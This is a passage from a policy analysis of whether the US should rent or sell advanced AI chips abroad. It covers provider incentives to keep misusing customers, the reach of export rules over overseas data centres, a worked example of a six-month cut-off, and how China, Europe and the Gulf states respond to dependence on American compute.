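A provider that notices misuse may lose a lot of money by cutting off the customer. Suppose it has rented out 10,000 chips for five years at $3 per chip-hour. If it ends access after six months, it gives up nearly $1.2 billion over the rest of the contract unless it finds another customer. RAND counts the second stream of revenue as an advantage of renting, but it also gives the provider a reason to keep an untrustworthy customer.

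Banks were also tempted not to report their customers. US law required them to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the law until 1985 and few banks complied. That year the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. AI developers might split their training runs to avoid being reported in the same way.

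The banks' experience and more recent cases suggest that providers will act if they face real penalties. Microsoft suspended Nayara four days after the EU listed it, and Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a formal order, although it disagreed with the order. Companies are much less likely to act quickly on suspicion alone. Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off the Israeli unit, and no law compelled it to do so. A government that wants to rely on rental therefore needs to be ready to issue orders.

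### Reaching the provider

An order works only against a provider that has to obey it. Chinese companies have mostly rented computing power outside the United States, and Tan suspects they avoid data centres inside the country because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. US law lets those agencies obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. This gives the US government a reason to favour renting to Chinese companies, but it may also deter the customers the government most wants to monitor.

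Until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the US government may have a clearer right to restrict the rental of computing power from a data centre in Johor than from one in the United States. BIS has long been able to attach conditions to chips that it allows a company to export, so members of Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on overseas data centres "quite doable". BIS has few such tools for data centres inside the United States.

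The November 2026 rule relies on BIS's power over exported chips, but rules for foreign operators are harder to enforce than to write. Tan cites government audits that found BIS was already stretched by checking hardware exports alone. Heim and Egan warned that American companies might respond to strict rules at home by transferring their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They therefore wanted the United States to agree on common checks with other countries that have many data centres, such as Japan, Singapore and the EU's members.

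### Ten thousand chips for six months

Suppose a company gets 10,000 H100s that will work for five years. If it buys them, it gets

10,000 chips × 5 years = 50,000 chip-years

of computing. If it rents them and the provider cuts it off after six months, it gets

10,000 chips × 0.5 years = 5,000 chip-years,

or 10 percent as much. With a life of only three or four years, as in RAND's estimate of how often companies replace their chips, the share rises to between 13 and 17 percent. The cut-off still prevents most of the use that a sale would have allowed.

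But if the company's training run took three months, it used only 2,500 chip-years, and the company has had the finished model for another three months. Those 2,500 chip-years are nearly eight times the computing DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The company can download the model's weights in minutes and run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training. The renter had time for only two such runs, compared with the 20 an owner could have done over the life of the chips.

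How much the cut-off achieves depends on which harm the government fears. It comes three months too late to stop the company from building a single dangerous model. But it denies the company 45,000 chip-years, which matters a great deal if the government fears that the company will improve its models year after year or use the chips to analyse millions of phone calls a day.

The proposed warnings would not necessarily help. Assume that the company rents month by month, and that the provider counts the most operations the chips could perform on 16-bit numbers:

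| Day of the rental | What happens |
|---:|---|
| 59 | The customer reaches 50 percent of the limit, and the provider gets its first warning |
| 91 | The training run ends, and the customer downloads the model |
| 94 | The customer reaches 80 percent, and the provider gets its second warning |
| 117 | The customer reaches 10²⁶ operations, and has to pass the identity check or lose access |

The provider would have about a month between the first warning and the end of the run to find out who the customer was. If the customer had signed a six-month contract at the start, the contracted total would already have exceeded the limit, and the provider could have checked who the customer was before the rental began. Rentals of this size usually involve long contracts, so an early check is realistic, but it would miss a customer that seemed harmless at first and later took on a military client.

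Heim and Egan had another answer to the timing problem. They expected American developers to build each new generation of models first, so the US government would learn about the dangers before a foreign customer could rent enough computing power to catch up. This was reasonable in 2023, because a new executive order required developers to report their safety tests to the government.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the American lead has sometimes been short. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, writes that DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out a little more than four months later. If a foreign model is finished four months after the American one comes out and takes three months to train, its training starts one month after the American release. If the US government took two months to assess the American model, it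 would have two months left to stop the foreign training run, but if the assessment took four months, the foreign model would already be finished.

### Pushing customers towards other suppliers

A customer who knows that a supplier can cut off its access has a reason to look for another supplier, so this power may become less useful as the supplier makes it more visible. Tang and Tran observe that a company with its own hardware is less exposed to sudden policy changes than one that rents. They add that strict customer checks can make a foreign government worry about espionage and prefer domestic computing power.

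Refusing to supply the customer at all may have the same effect. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop better ones of its own and eventually weaken America's lead. Tan makes a similar point about cloud controls, and adds that the United States can "pull this lever only once". If it cuts off Chinese renters now, it can't threaten to do so in a later crisis. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need for magnets.

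China's policies suggest that it wants its own chips whatever the US offers. It discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after the US government allowed them, and Tang and Tran report that it has approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones. The choice between renting, selling and refusing may therefore have less effect on China's motivation to make its own chips than on how much computing power it has in the meantime. But refusing gives Chinese chip makers a larger market, which can speed up their work even if the government's goals stay the same.

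For now, Chinese developers have limited alternatives. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also found that weak domestic chips leave Chinese developers dependent on foreign cloud computing. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract is consistent with that finding, since the company committed to a large rental that American policy could interrupt.

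The November rule is an early test of how customers respond. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the economist Haishi Li, who expects the rule to raise Chinese AI companies' costs and slow their innovation. He also calls the controls "great news" for Chinese chip makers, who now have the home market to themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, and that domestic chip makers can't meet demand but might begin to catch up in 2027. If he is right, a threat to cut off Chinese renters will weaken each year, which is a reason to use it early, though Tan's point about a future crisis is a reason to wait.

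#### Europe

America's allies have also become uneasy about depending on the United States. Egan reported that by July 2025 even close allies were calling for AI computing power from elsewhere. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The United States had imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, who reportedly lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself.

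The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave European politicians a stronger example. So far they have mostly responded with plans, and an office program is much easier to replace than a cluster of accelerators. The gigafactories will probably need American chips too. A European company that owned those chips could keep using them during a dispute with Washington, but if export controls were extended to Europe, it would need American approval to buy the next generation.

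#### The Gulf states

Dependence on American suppliers has also drawn customers away from Chinese suppliers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms as a condition of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft in 2024, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. It gained access to advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models, which were better than what Huawei could offer.

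The Gulf states are trying to avoid relying on a single country. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that European companies have returned to Gulf markets, giving local governments a way to diversify. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) urges those governments to build national computing capacity quickly and connect it across the region later. The institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* concludes that the Gulf states could pursue their ambitions without the United States, though working with China instead would take longer and be more complex.

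A company can also run open models on its own chips to avoid relying on access that a provider can withdraw. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the Biden administration's planned limits on chip exports would encourage the affected countries to adopt open models, many of them Chinese.

Egan proposes keeping partners on American technology by supplying them generously with computing power below the most advanced level, while the largest training runs stay in the United States and its closest allies. She supports the May 2025 agreement with the Emirates, which provides for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, as long as it includes strong security measures. If the two governments fell out, the Emirates could keep using the chips that had already arrived. But Washington would make a new decision about each year's delivery, which is more often than it would under a five-year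 rental.
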